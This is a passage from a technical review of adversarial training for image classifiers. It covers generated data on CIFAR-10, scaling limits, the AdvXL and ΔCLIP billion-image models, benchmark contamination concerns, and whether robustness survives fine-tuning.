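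Training on more images also needs a larger network. With 200,000 added images, Uesato and colleagues found that robust accuracy was low even on the training images, so the network was too small to fit the data and was no longer overfitting. Increasing its depth from 34 to 106 layers raised robust accuracy from 53.4% to 56.3%.

### Generating the images instead

Tiny Images has a limited number of pictures that fit CIFAR-10's classes, so later work used generated ones. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, used a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into an image by removing the noise step by step. They trained it on CIFAR-10's training images and specified the class of each image it generated, so every generated image came with a label.

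The next table compares networks with the same architecture, all tested with AutoAttack at 8/255. The first two rows show the 2021 RobustBench leaders, as listed in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021). The other figures come from Wang, Pang and colleagues.

| Images added to CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| none | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| images from outside CIFAR-10 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
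| 100 million from an older diffusion model | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| 1 million from the newer model | 92.0% | 65.5% |
| 5 million from the newer model | 92.6% | 67.9% |
| 50 million from the newer model | 93.3% | 70.7% |

The exact figure for the last row is 70.69%. One million images from the newer diffusion model were nearly as useful as 100 million from the older one, so image quality matters as well as quantity. The runs with more images also trained for longer, which accounts for some of the improvement in the last three rows.

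A generator trained on 50,000 images can usefully add to those same images, even though it has no other source of information about what frogs or trucks look like. It can produce endless variations, so the network cannot simply memorise its training set. Wang, Pang and colleagues found that overfitting disappeared.

Generated images seem to help more, though, when the generator has learned from additional data. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, robust accuracy was 21.6% without generated images. It rose to 23.4% with a million images from a generator trained on TinyImageNet, and to 31.3% with a million from a generator trained on all of ImageNet.

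### Is there a ceiling?

How far would still more data and computation take this? Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tried to predict the answer for CIFAR-10. They adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images of varying quality, then fitted a formula to the results:

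$$L = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E$$

L is the loss on attacked test images combined with the loss on clean ones, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The exponents a and b describe how quickly the loss falls as N and D grow. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and dataset. Both B and E depend on image quality, and worse images raise E.

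The team used the fitted formulas to divide computation between network size and data, then trained a network on 300 million generated images. It reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 71.1% for the previous best. This took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, for a dataset of tiny images in ten classes.

The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. It also predicts that matching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ operations, around a billion times as many as the best network used. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that this would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available. This extrapolation spans nine orders of magnitude and could easily be wrong. It also assumes the same type of network and training method throughout.

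A small experiment with people also suggests that robustness has a limit. The team showed people attacked images that had fooled the best network, and estimated that people would score only about 90% on attacked images. In about a tenth of cases, the attack had changed the picture so much that its original label no longer fitted. For example, one test image labelled "horse" no longer looked like a horse to people. A network that disagrees with the label of such an image may be right, so a perfect score is not a sensible goal. The best network is about 26 points short of a perfect score, but about 16 points short of the estimated human score.

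Such images seem to result from attacking robust networks. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work which found that adversarial examples fool people more easily when the attacked network has had robust training. A likely reason is that a robust network relies more on the features that people use, so an attacker has to change those features to fool it.

### Are the generated images too close to the test?

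RobustBench uses a standard test, but entrants choose their own training data. Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking RobustBench* that this may inflate the scores of models trained on generated images. They compared the features of training and test images and found that large generated datasets contain images much closer to the test images than the original training set does. Robustness improved most on the test images with the closest matches. Training on roughly the closest 1% of the generated images could give about the same robustness as training on all of them.

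They call this an "implicit information advantage", because the network in effect trains on near-copies of the test images. A generator that produces tens of millions of pictures of ten kinds of object will by chance produce some that closely resemble any given test image, so they do not attribute the advantage to cheating.

The problem is less serious if the generated set covers new photographs of frogs and trucks as densely as it covers the test set. The robustness would then be real, although limited to pictures of that kind. The experiment with 1% of the images does not settle this, because finding the closest matches requires access to the test set. Measuring robust accuracy on newly collected photographs would be a more direct check. It is unclear whether anyone has published a reply to the criticism.

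An earlier experiment suggests that realistic images help even when nobody selects them with the test set in mind. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) describes sorting 6 million generated images into ten groups by how easily a separate network could tell them from real ones. Robust accuracy was up to four percentage points higher after training on the most realistic group than on the least realistic.

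### From 32-pixel images to the web

Adversarial training's tolerance of wrong labels is the finding most likely to carry over to web-scale data. It held for both random and systematic errors, and the argument behind it, that stability does not depend on the label, applies to images of any size. However, web labels are messier than those in the experiments, where each image had exactly one correct class.

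Selecting relevant images is harder when pre-training a general-purpose encoder. With CIFAR-10, a network can learn to recognise pictures that belong to none of the ten classes. A general-purpose encoder has no fixed list of classes, and its developers don't know which tasks it will later be used for. A picture that doesn't help to tell aircraft apart may be useful for identifying birds.

A shortage of images should be much less of a problem. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many brightness values as one of 32 by 32. If the artificial task were a good guide, robustness at the same ε would need about seven times as many examples. Facebook's collection of 3.5 billion Instagram images is 70,000 times the size of CIFAR-10's training set. The comparison is rough, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are similar, whereas the noise in the artificial task is independent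 in every entry. But a network that sees each of several billion images only once or twice has little opportunity to memorise them.

The 90% ceiling may not apply to larger images either. It applies to changes of up to 8/255 in very small pictures, where altering a few pixels can make one animal look like another. Larger images contain more detail, and ImageNet tests often limit changes to 4/255, so a smaller share of attacked images may lose their original meaning.

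With billions of images, network size and training compute are therefore likely to be the main limits. Uesato and colleagues already needed a deeper network for 200,000 additional images, and Bartoldson and colleagues used more than 10²¹ operations to train on images with one forty-ninth as many pixels as a typical ImageNet model takes as input.

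## Has a billion-image model been trained adversarially, and what did it achieve?

Billion-image models have been trained adversarially at least twice. A team at UC Santa Cruz adversarially trained a network with a billion weights on DataComp-1B, an open collection of about 1.3 billion image-text pairs, and raised the best robust accuracy on ImageNet from 59.6% to 71.0%. Some of the same researchers then adversarially pre-trained a version of CLIP. It correctly classifies 60% of ImageNet's test images under attack, without training on ImageNet's labels. Both projects kept the computation manageable by using small images and weak attacks for most of the training.

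### How AdvXL saves computation

Wang, Li and colleagues call their method AdvXL. Before it, the largest adversarially trained image networks had about 200 million weights. AdvXL divides training into two stages:

1. In a long first stage, the images measure 112 by 112 pixels and the attack is PGD-1, which takes a single step.
2. In a short second stage, the images measure 224 by 224 pixels and the attack is PGD-3.

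A vision transformer's computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of patches. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a full-size image gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches and a small one gives 7 × 7 = 49, a quarter as many. By the K + 1 rule, each update takes four passes through the network with PGD-3 and two with PGD-1. The first stage, which uses small images and PGD-1, therefore needs about 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8 as much computation per image as the second, which uses full-size images and PGD-3.

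In the default schedule on ImageNet, the model trains on 256 million images in the first stage, counting repeats, and 38.4 million in the second. The second stage has 13% of the images but takes about 55% of the computation. Even so, the whole run takes about a quarter of the computation it would need with full-size images and PGD-3 throughout.

To see how much these savings lowered accuracy, the team trained ViT-B, a transformer with 87 million weights, on ImageNet in several ways. The table compares ways of reducing the images in the first stage. The team measured all scores after the second stage, using PGD-20 for robust accuracy.

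| Images in the first stage | First-stage compute | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 pixels wide | 1 | 75.5% | 54.5% |
| shrunk to 160 | 0.5 | 74.7% | 53.9% |
| shrunk to 112 | 0.25 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| shrunk to 96 | 0.18 | 70.0% | 49.9% |
| 224, only one block of patches kept | 0.25 | 70.6% | 49.3% |
| 224, a random quarter of patches kept | 0.25 | 67.3% | 46.5% |

Shrinking the images to 112 pixels lowered robust accuracy by 2 points. Removing a random three quarters of the patches saved the same amount of computation but lowered robust accuracy by 8 points. A shrunken photograph of a Boeing 737 still shows the whole aircraft, even if the windows blur together, while a random quarter of the patches may leave out the tail and both engines.

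Using a weaker attack in the first stage did not reduce robustness. ViT-B ended with 52.5% robust accuracy whether the first stage used one attack step (PGD-1) or three (PGD-3), and its clean accuracy was slightly higher with one (73.0% against 71.8%). In the second stage, switching from PGD-1 to PGD-3 raised robust accuracy from 50.6% to 52.5% but lowered clean accuracy from 75.0% to 73.0%.

Without the second stage, the network's robust accuracy was only 39.3%. Adding that stage gave much better results than spending the same extra computation on a longer first stage. Single-step training did not cause catastrophic overfitting here, since that would have brought accuracy under PGD-20 close to zero rather than 39.3%. For its larger networks, the team used PGD-2 in the first stage, which may have made such overfitting less likely.

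### Using captions as targets

AdvXL needs a target for each image that the attack can push the model away from. ImageNet provides a class label, but DataComp-1B has only captions. For web images, the team therefore used CLIP's contrastive loss with a text encoder that had already finished training:

$$\min_{\theta_I}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_I(x_i+\delta_i),\, f_T(c_i)\big)\right]$$

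Here x_i is an image in the batch, c_i is its caption, δ_i is the attacker's change to the image, and L is the contrastive loss over the whole batch. Training updates only θ_I, the weights of the image encoder f_I, so the text encoder f_T stays frozen.

The text encoder is frozen, so the caption "737 at the gate" always produces the same features, which serve as a fixed target for the attack, much like a class label.

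The text encoder adds little computation because the attack changes only the images. Its size also had little effect on robust accuracy, which was 62.2%, 62.2% and 62.3% when the team trained a larger transformer, ViT-L, on LAION-400M with text encoders of three sizes.

### Larger networks needed more images

Wang, Li and colleagues then used larger networks and datasets and trained for longer. Every run in the table ended with the same second stage of 38.4 million full-size images. Compute is relative to the first row, and robust accuracy is again under PGD-20.

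| Network | Data added to ImageNet | Images seen in the first stage | Compute | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | none | 256 million | 1 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L | none | 256 million | 3 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H | none | 256 million | 11 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 3 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 7 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
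| ViT-H | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 16 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 18 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 77 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

With training on ImageNet alone, the larger ViT-H used more than three times as much computation as ViT-L, but its robust accuracy was only 0.2 points higher. In Wang, Li and colleagues' earlier preprint, ViT-H scored 0.2 points lower than ViT-L, so the difference is probably noise. With ImageNet-21K, ViT-H was 2.2 points better. That comparison is imperfect because ViT-H trained on even smaller images, 84 pixels wide, and against a two-step attack.

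More varied data helped even without longer training. Adding ImageNet-21K raised ViT-L's robust accuracy by 1.4 points, although the total number of images used in training, counting repeats, stayed the same. Training longer on this larger dataset added another 2.2 points, whereas longer training on ImageNet alone had brought diminishing gains.

Comparing the ViT-H runs with and without DataComp-1B gives the best estimate of what web images contributed, because both runs used the same network, attacks and second stage. Adding DataComp-1B raised robust accuracy from 54.9% to 68.2% and clean accuracy from 76.5% to 83.3%. But that run also trained on 20 times as many images in the first stage, counting repeats, so the gains reflect both more data and longer training. Training longer on ImageNet alone helped only a little, which suggests that the greater variety of images accounts for much of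 the gains.

From the first row to the last, robust accuracy rose by 15.7 points as computation increased 77-fold, or about 2.5 points for each doubling. Between the last two rows, it rose by about 2.8 points per doubling, so the gains show no sign yet of levelling off. These eight runs can't be used to predict where the gains would level off, because several factors often changed at once. Bartoldson and colleagues could estimate a ceiling for CIFAR-10 because they measured the effects of network size, dataset size and image quality separately. Nobody seems to have done this for adversarial training on web images.

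The best architecture also depended on scale. With ImageNet alone, the convolutional ConvNeXt-B reached 54.2% robust accuracy and ViT-B 52.5%. With LAION-400M, ViT-L reached 62.2% and ConvNeXt-L only 58.5%. Swin transformers, which had held the record, were hard to train on small images. Their attention works in windows of 7 by 7 positions, but an image 112 pixels wide leaves a grid of only about 3 by 3 in the last part of the network.

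### The ImageNet record

For their best models, Wang, Li and colleagues added a brief third stage with images 336 pixels wide. They also trained a larger transformer, ViT-g, with about a billion weights. The next table shows accuracy on 5,000 ImageNet images under AutoAttack, with three different limits on the attacker. The first allows each brightness value to change by at most 4/255. The second caps the Euclidean size of the whole change at 2, enough to turn four values from minimum to maximum. The third caps the sum of all changes at 75, enough to turn 75 values from minimum to maximum.

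| Model | Clean accuracy | Each value, 4/255 | Euclidean size, 2 | Sum, 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L variant, tested at 224 pixels | 77.0% | 57.7% | 47.0% | 22.2% |
| ConvNeXt-L variant, tested at 320 pixels | 78.2% | 59.4% | 56.2% | 33.8% |
| Swin-L, the earlier record | 78.9% | 59.6% | not reported | not reported |
| AdvXL, ViT-H | 83.9% | 69.8% | 69.8% | 46.0% |
| AdvXL, ViT-g | 83.9% | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

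The Swin-L comes from Liu, Dong and colleagues, who measured 62.3% for their most robust model in their own test. That test used only 1,000 images, which may explain the difference.

AdvXL's networks trained only against the first type of attack, but they also beat earlier models on the other two, by about 14 and 13 points. Both gains are measured against the ConvNeXt row for 320-pixel images, which is the fairer of the two ConvNeXt rows because AdvXL's final stage used 336-pixel images. Testing the same ConvNeXt network on larger images raised its accuracy by 9 points under the Euclidean limit and by 12 under the limit on the sum, probably because the attacker has to spread the same total change over twice as many pixels.

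AdvXL's clean accuracy was also 5 points higher than Swin-L's. Robustness still seems to reduce clean accuracy, though. The best transformer that Singh and colleagues pre-trained on Instagram images, without adversarial training, reached 88.6% on ImageNet.

The team estimates that training ViT-g took about 12 times as much computation as the earlier record, and would have taken about 250 times as much without the savings. In the preprint, these figures were 15 and over 300, because the estimate of the computation for the earlier record was lower.

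The ratio of 250 to 12 is about 20, and counting patches gives roughly the same figure. ViT-g uses patches of 14 by 14 pixels, so an 84-pixel image has 6 × 6 = 36 patches and a 336-pixel image has 24 × 24 = 576. If one unit of computation is one patch in one pass, an 84-pixel first-stage image attacked with PGD-2 needs three passes, or 36 × 3 = 108 units. A 336-pixel image attacked with PGD-3 needs four passes, or 576 × 4 = 2,304 units, which is about 21 times as many. Compared with 224-pixel images, the saving would be a factor of about 9.

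These savings also limit what the model learned from the web. In the first stage it trained on 5.12 billion images, about four passes over DataComp-1B, but they were only 84 pixels wide. The later stages used larger images, but these came from ImageNet. The model that reached 71.0% had therefore finished its training on the same kind of photographs, with the same 1,000 classes, as in the test.

### ΔCLIP: robust zero-shot classification

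Wang, Xie and colleagues left out the final training on ImageNet. They trained their model, ΔCLIP, on DataComp-1B with the same adversarial contrastive loss and a frozen text encoder, and used it for zero-shot classification.

Half of the captions they used were the original web text, and half were synthetic captions from a re-captioned version of the dataset. They also trained the model to predict the words of the caption, which improved both clean accuracy and robustness in early experiments. The text encoder had ordinary pre-training beforehand, on the same schedule.

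Training had three stages, each with larger images and stronger attacks than the one before. The last column gives each stage's estimated share of the computation, found by multiplying the numbers of patches, passes and images. The estimate excludes the computation used to predict captions.

| Stage | Image width | Attack | Budget | Images seen | Share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 pixels | PGD-2 | 4/255 | 5.12 billion | 52% |
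| 2 | 224 pixels | PGD-3 | 4/255 | 512 million | 28% |
| 3 | 336 pixels | PGD-4 | 8/255 | 128 million | 20% |

By the same count, ΔCLIP took about three times as much computation as AdvXL's ViT-H, a network of the same type, mostly because it used 112-pixel images instead of 84-pixel ones in the first stage and trained on far more images in the later stages. Training ΔCLIP took about a week on a TPU v4-512 pod, a large cluster of Google's AI chips.

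ΔCLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet is 74.8% on clean images and 60.0% under attack at 4/255. A large CLIP model from OpenAI scores 76.6% on clean images and zero under attack. The table compares the two models on a selection of the other test sets. It leaves out CLIP's accuracy under attack, which is also zero on every other set.

| Test set | CLIP, clean | ΔCLIP, clean | ΔCLIP, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
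| Stanford Cars (car models) | 79.4% | 91.7% | 88.0% |
| aircraft variants | 33.3% | 40.3% | 30.4% |
| Oxford Pets (cat and dog breeds) | 93.6% | 92.1% | 78.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 74.4% | 78.1% | 43.8% |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 61.0% | 68.3% | 57.4% |
| ObjectNet (unusual angles and backgrounds) | 71.7% | 63.3% | 42.9% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs chosen for difficulty) | 77.5% | 46.1% | 21.6% |
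| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 61.4% | 37.8% | 5.0% |

How well ΔCLIP's robustness transfers depends heavily on the type of image. On the aircraft task, it is almost as accurate under attack as CLIP is on clean images. An attack lowers its accuracy by only 4 points on car models, but by 34 on CIFAR-100. On satellite images, it is much less accurate than CLIP even without an attack, and an attack removes nearly all of its remaining accuracy. DataComp-1B may contain few satellite images, or small images and adversarial training may have removed the fine textures that distinguish types of land. The published results don't separate these explanations.

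ΔCLIP also has mixed results under natural distribution shift, beating OpenAI's CLIP on drawings but doing worse on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. Wang, Xie and colleagues note that OpenAI's private training data tends to give CLIP an advantage on ImageNet-A. An ordinary CLIP model trained on LAION-400M scores 46.5% on ImageNet-A, almost the same as ΔCLIP, and 59.9% on ObjectNet, below ΔCLIP. ΔCLIP's lower scores than OpenAI's CLIP on these two sets may therefore be due more to differences in training data than to adversarial training.

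The team describes ΔCLIP's clean accuracy as on a par with ordinary CLIP models. This probably understates how much clean accuracy is lost in making a model robust, because ΔCLIP is larger than those models and was trained on about three times as many distinct image-text pairs. An ordinary model with the same network, data and captions would be a fairer comparison, and would probably be more accurate than ΔCLIP.

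The robust accuracies also come from a weaker test than AdvXL's. The team attacked 1,000 images per dataset with two of AutoAttack's four attacks. Using all four might lower the 60.0%, and with so few images, chance could move it by about three points in either direction. Still, the best CLIP model with brief adversarial fine-tuning scored far lower in the same test, at 42.5%.

### Synthetic images and the current record

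In *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) report 71.54% robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack, slightly above AdvXL's record. They added computer-generated images, as others had done for CIFAR-10, and used larger models. Earlier attempts to use synthetic images for ImageNet had brought only limited improvements.

They also report that the training loss began to oscillate as they scaled up, and that this led to adversarial overfitting. In adversarial overfitting, which is different from catastrophic overfitting, a network becomes more robust on its training images but not on new ones. They attribute part of their result to strategies that reduce this effect.

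The improvement over AdvXL is about half a percentage point, or 27 images on a test of 5,000, which is too few to say with confidence that one model is more robust than the other. It is unknown whether Pan and colleagues' criticism, that generated images can be too close to the test images, also applies here. Close matches should be less common for the same number of generated images, because a generator has to cover 1,000 classes for ImageNet instead of ten.

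Neither result appears in the table of downloadable models that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues publish with version 1.1.1 of the *RobustBench* software. The best ImageNet model in the table is another Swin-L, with 59.68% at 4/255, almost 12 points below the published record. Researchers have to submit their own models, so the table can miss important results. The full leaderboard contains a few more models.

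Nobody seems to have carried out a larger adversarial pre-training run in 2026, but researchers still use the existing models. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, for instance, tests two AdvXL encoders inside the chatbot LLaVA.

### Changes outside the training budget

The ImageNet and zero-shot results are for an attacker who can change each brightness value by at most 4/255. Someone who can edit an image freely has no reason to stay within that limit. ΔCLIP's last training stage used a limit of 8/255, but its zero-shot tests used only 4/255, so they do not show whether training at the higher limit made it robust to larger changes.

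Both models were also trained against only one type of attack. The protection carries over only partly to other types, as ViT-g's 46.7% under the limit on the sum shows. Training against several types at once might help, but it would require more computation or fewer steps for each attack.

AdvXL's main results also do not include a test of corruptions such as blur, noise or fog. Croce and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results suggest such a test would be worthwhile. Under the heaviest fog, an ordinary network classified 74.4% of images correctly, while three adversarially trained networks scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. One of the three, from Carmon and colleagues, had trained on 500,000 additional images and scored 31.1%. Fog is an exception on CIFAR-10, where adversarial training helps on average across corruptions. On ImageNet, though, adversarial training substantially raised ConvNeXt-L's average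 corruption error, and it is not known whether training on a billion images would prevent that.

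## Does a robust pre-trained model stay robust after fine-tuning?

A robust pre-trained model may keep most of its robustness on a new task or lose nearly all of it. If the encoder stays frozen and its features are also stable on the new images, the new classifier inherits some robustness without further adversarial training. Fine-tuning the whole model on clean images often destroys that robustness, but using adversarial examples instead usually builds on it.

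### Why a frozen encoder limits the damage

In linear probing, let h(x) be the frozen encoder's features for image x, and let w_c be the new final layer's list of weights for class c. The score for class c is w_c · h(x), and the model predicts the class with the highest score. Suppose the correct class is y and an attacker adds a perturbation δ. The lead of y over another class j then changes by

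$$\big|(w_y-w_j)\cdot\big(h(x+\delta)-h(x)\big)\big| \;\le\; \|w_y-w_j\|_2\;\|h(x+\delta)-h(x)\|_2$$

This is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. The first length depends only on the new layer, and the second only on the frozen encoder. If the encoder's features hardly change under attack, the scores can't change much either, unless the new layer has very large weights.

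For example, suppose "737-300" leads "737-400" by 1.5, and the difference between their weights has length 2. The attacker must move the features by at least 0.75 to reverse the order. If no permitted perturbation moves them by more than 0.5, the attack fails. If some perturbation moves them by 1.0, the attack might succeed, but only if the features move in the right direction.

Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, proved this condition for single images and a related bound on the average loss. For cross-entropy, the bound over n images is

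$$\text{average rise in loss} \;\le\; 2\,\max_c\|w_c\|_2\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\delta}\|h(x_i+\delta)-h(x_i)\|_2$$

They call the average on the right the adversarial sensitivity score. Computing it requires no labels, so a developer can estimate it on pictures from a new task before training anything.

The bound is loose. For an encoder adversarially trained on CIFAR-100 and a linear probe for CIFAR-10, it allows the loss to rise by 8.6, but the actual rise was 0.74. The bound does correctly imply that keeping the new layer's weights small helps. When the team penalised large weights, the largest weight norm fell from 4.4 to 2.1, and the loss rose by 0.46 instead of 0.74.

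The condition for single images is also stricter than necessary. The team tested it with an encoder adversarially trained on ImageNet and a probe for Intel Image, a set of photographs of landscapes and streets. The condition held for 56.2% of the test images, and all of those resisted the attack. But robust accuracy was 85.3%, so the model also classified many images correctly under attack when they did not meet the condition. These checks are not proof, because the team used an attack to estimate how far the features could move, and a stronger attack might move them further.

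An encoder with a low sensitivity score on its pre-training images can still have a high score on other datasets. The ImageNet encoder scored 1.3 on ImageNet and 2.8 on Intel Image, but 15.7 on CIFAR-10 and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes. Nern and colleagues attribute the high scores to distribution shift, since enlarging such small pictures to ImageNet's size produces images unlike any the encoder trained on.

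Full fine-tuning removes the guarantee altogether. It changes h itself, so a sensitivity score measured beforehand no longer applies.

### Frozen, partly updated and fully updated encoders

Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*, tested how much of a robust network can be retrained on clean images before it loses its robustness. They took networks adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and divided each into 17 blocks. They reset the last block and retrained it on clean images from the same dataset, then did the same with the last two blocks, and so on. Retraining only the last blocks did not reduce accuracy under the PGD-20 attack, and at first raised it slightly. As they retrained more blocks, robustness dropped suddenly. The earlier blocks therefore seem to supply most of the robustness, and the later ones can be retrained on clean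 images without losing it.

They next froze entire encoders and trained only a new final layer on clean images from a different dataset. The table compares the results with adversarial training on the new task. The attacker's budget was 8/255 for the first two rows and 5/255 for the others.

| Encoder trained on | New task | Clean accuracy, ordinary encoder | Clean accuracy, robust encoder | Robust accuracy, robust encoder | Robust accuracy, adversarial training on the task |
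|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 83.1% | 72.1% | 17.7% | 45.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 49.7% | 41.6% | 11.6% | 22.8% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 90.5% | 88.3% | 22.7% | 53.1% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | 72.8% | 68.9% | 15.2% | 29.5% |

Ordinary encoders had a robust accuracy of at most 0.05%. The frozen robust encoders reached between two fifths and just over half of the robust accuracy of direct adversarial training, although the new layer was never trained on adversarial examples.

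Robustness transferred better when the new task was similar to the old one. The team split CIFAR-100 into two halves of 50 classes and adversarially trained an encoder on one half. Robust accuracy was 25.2% with a new final layer for the same 50 classes and 15.9% with a new final layer for the other 50.

Direct adversarial training has a large advantage on CIFAR because the dataset has 50,000 training images. With very few images per class, the frozen robust encoder did better on both clean and attacked images, even against the same encoder after adversarial fine-tuning. This matters for tasks with few training images, such as recognising aircraft variants. Freezing the encoder also took about a third of the computation of adversarial fine-tuning with a three-step attack.

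A weak attack can easily make a model look more robust than it is. When the team replaced the single new layer with several, accuracy under PGD-20 rose, even on an ordinary encoder, where it went from zero to 6.6% with five hidden layers. An attack with a different loss brought the ordinary encoder's accuracy back to zero, so the apparent gain was gradient masking. The robust encoder stayed robust under both attacks.

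Nern and colleagues compared linear probing with full fine-tuning on the same encoders. They also tried linear probing followed by full fine-tuning, which trains the final layer before the encoder's weights change. Each cell in the table below shows clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

| Robust encoder trained on | New task | Linear probe | Full fine-tuning | Probe, then full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
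| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 70.9% / 42.2% | 94.2% / 3.9% | 93.9% / 1.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 84.0% / 56.2% | 95.1% / 40.0% | 95.0% / 36.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 78.5% / 56.8% | 90.1% / 7.5% | 89.2% / 27.1% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 92.4% / 15.8% | 98.6% / 38.4% | 98.5% / 44.5% |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 87.2% / 0.0% | 95.7% / 63.5% | 95.6% / 73.9% |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 91.2% / 85.3% | 93.9% / 85.8% | 93.9% / 85.9% |

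Fully fine-tuning the CIFAR-100 encoder raised clean accuracy by 11 to 23 points but lowered robust accuracy on every task, in two cases to below 10%. Fully fine-tuning the ImageNet encoder never lowered robust accuracy and sometimes raised it greatly.

The sensitivity scores help explain the difference. The CIFAR-100 encoder's features were already stable on CIFAR-10, and full fine-tuning raised its score from 1.0 to 8.9. The ImageNet encoder's features were very unstable on Fashion-MNIST, and fine-tuning lowered its score from 53.2 to 9.0. Freezing an encoder leaves its features unchanged, so it helps only if they are already stable on the new images. This pattern is plausible but not established, since it is based on only two encoders and three tasks.

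### Does corruption robustness survive?

Fine-tuning can also erase corruption robustness, depending on the task and the architecture. *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (Yamada and Otani, 2022) compares three versions of ResNet-50 with Swin-T, a transformer of similar size. One ResNet-50 had ordinary ImageNet training, and the other two had trained on altered images to make them robust to corruption, using methods called ANT and DeepAug+AugMix. Swin-T had no such extra training.

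The measure was the share of its performance a model lost when the 15 corruptions from ImageNet-C were applied to the new task's images. With frozen encoders, much of the benefit of training on altered images carried over. In object detection, noise reduced the performance of the ordinary ResNet-50 by 36.1%, the ANT version by 21.9%, the DeepAug+AugMix version by 16.4%, and Swin-T by 18.0%.

After full fine-tuning, the two specially trained networks still did better than the ordinary ResNet-50 at detecting and outlining objects, but Swin-T was now the most robust on both tasks. On CIFAR-10, neither specially trained network did better than the ordinary one. Yamada and Otani suggest that fine-tuning can overwrite robustness stored in the weights but not robustness that comes from the architecture. They compared only two architectures, so the advantage could be specific to Swin.

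Yamada and Otani also fully fine-tuned four networks that had been trained against attacks of different Euclidean sizes, and again tested them on corrupted images. The network trained against the weakest attack was the most robust to corruption on ImageNet, but it lost the largest share of its performance on the new tasks. They conclude that adversarial pre-training does not help robustness to transfer. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that corruption robustness on ImageNet is a poor guide to corruption robustness after fine-tuning. It did not test whether the fine-tuned networks could still resist attacks.

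### Adding attacks to fine-tuning

A developer with enough compute can also run attacks during fine-tuning. Robust pre-training then leads to a better result than the same fine-tuning would give without it.

In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) adversarially pre-trained a network on ImageNet shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. They adversarially fine-tuned all of its weights for only five passes over CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, compared with 100 passes for a network trained from scratch. The table gives accuracy on clean images and under a PGD-20 attack at 8/255.

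| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, from scratch | 87.3% | 45.8% | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Adversarial pre-training and fine-tuning | 87.1% | 57.4% | 59.2% | 33.5% |

Robust accuracy rose by about ten points while clean accuracy hardly changed. Pre-training without attacks provided little robustness. When the team adversarially trained only the final layer, robust accuracy was 46.6% on CIFAR-10 and 26.1% on CIFAR-100, slightly higher than with training from scratch. Most of the improvement therefore required updating the encoder.

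One possible explanation is that the network had seen many more pictures of CIFAR-10's classes. To test this, the team removed 153 related classes from the pre-training set. Robust accuracy, measured on a smaller network, fell by only about one point, so robust features learned from other kinds of objects were nearly as useful.

*TWINS* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) compared three starting points for adversarial fine-tuning on smaller tasks. On photographs of 200 bird species, accuracy under a PGD-10 attack at 8/255 was 3.7% from random weights, 19.7% from an ordinary ImageNet encoder and 26.6% from a robust one. Clean accuracy was 12.4%, 53.3% and 65.7% respectively. Ordinary pre-training provided most of the gain in both measures, and robust pre-training added another seven points of accuracy under attack and twelve of clean accuracy.

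**Encoders trained on web images.** The robust encoders in these experiments were trained on ImageNet or smaller datasets. AdvXL gives indirect evidence at a larger scale. Its networks were trained on web images and then adversarially on ImageNet, and they kept the benefit of the earlier training. But ImageNet has far more labelled images than many practical tasks, which may have only a few thousand.

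*A Guide to Robust Generalization* covers such smaller tasks, but all five of its robust encoders were pre-trained on ImageNet. Robust pre-training was best when fine-tuning was short or limited to the final layer, and it brought only small gains in larger networks. Too little pre-training data might explain those small gains, since AdvXL's larger networks also gained little until they trained on more images. These results therefore don't show how well AdvXL or ΔCLIP would adapt to a small task.

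### Methods that try to preserve robustness

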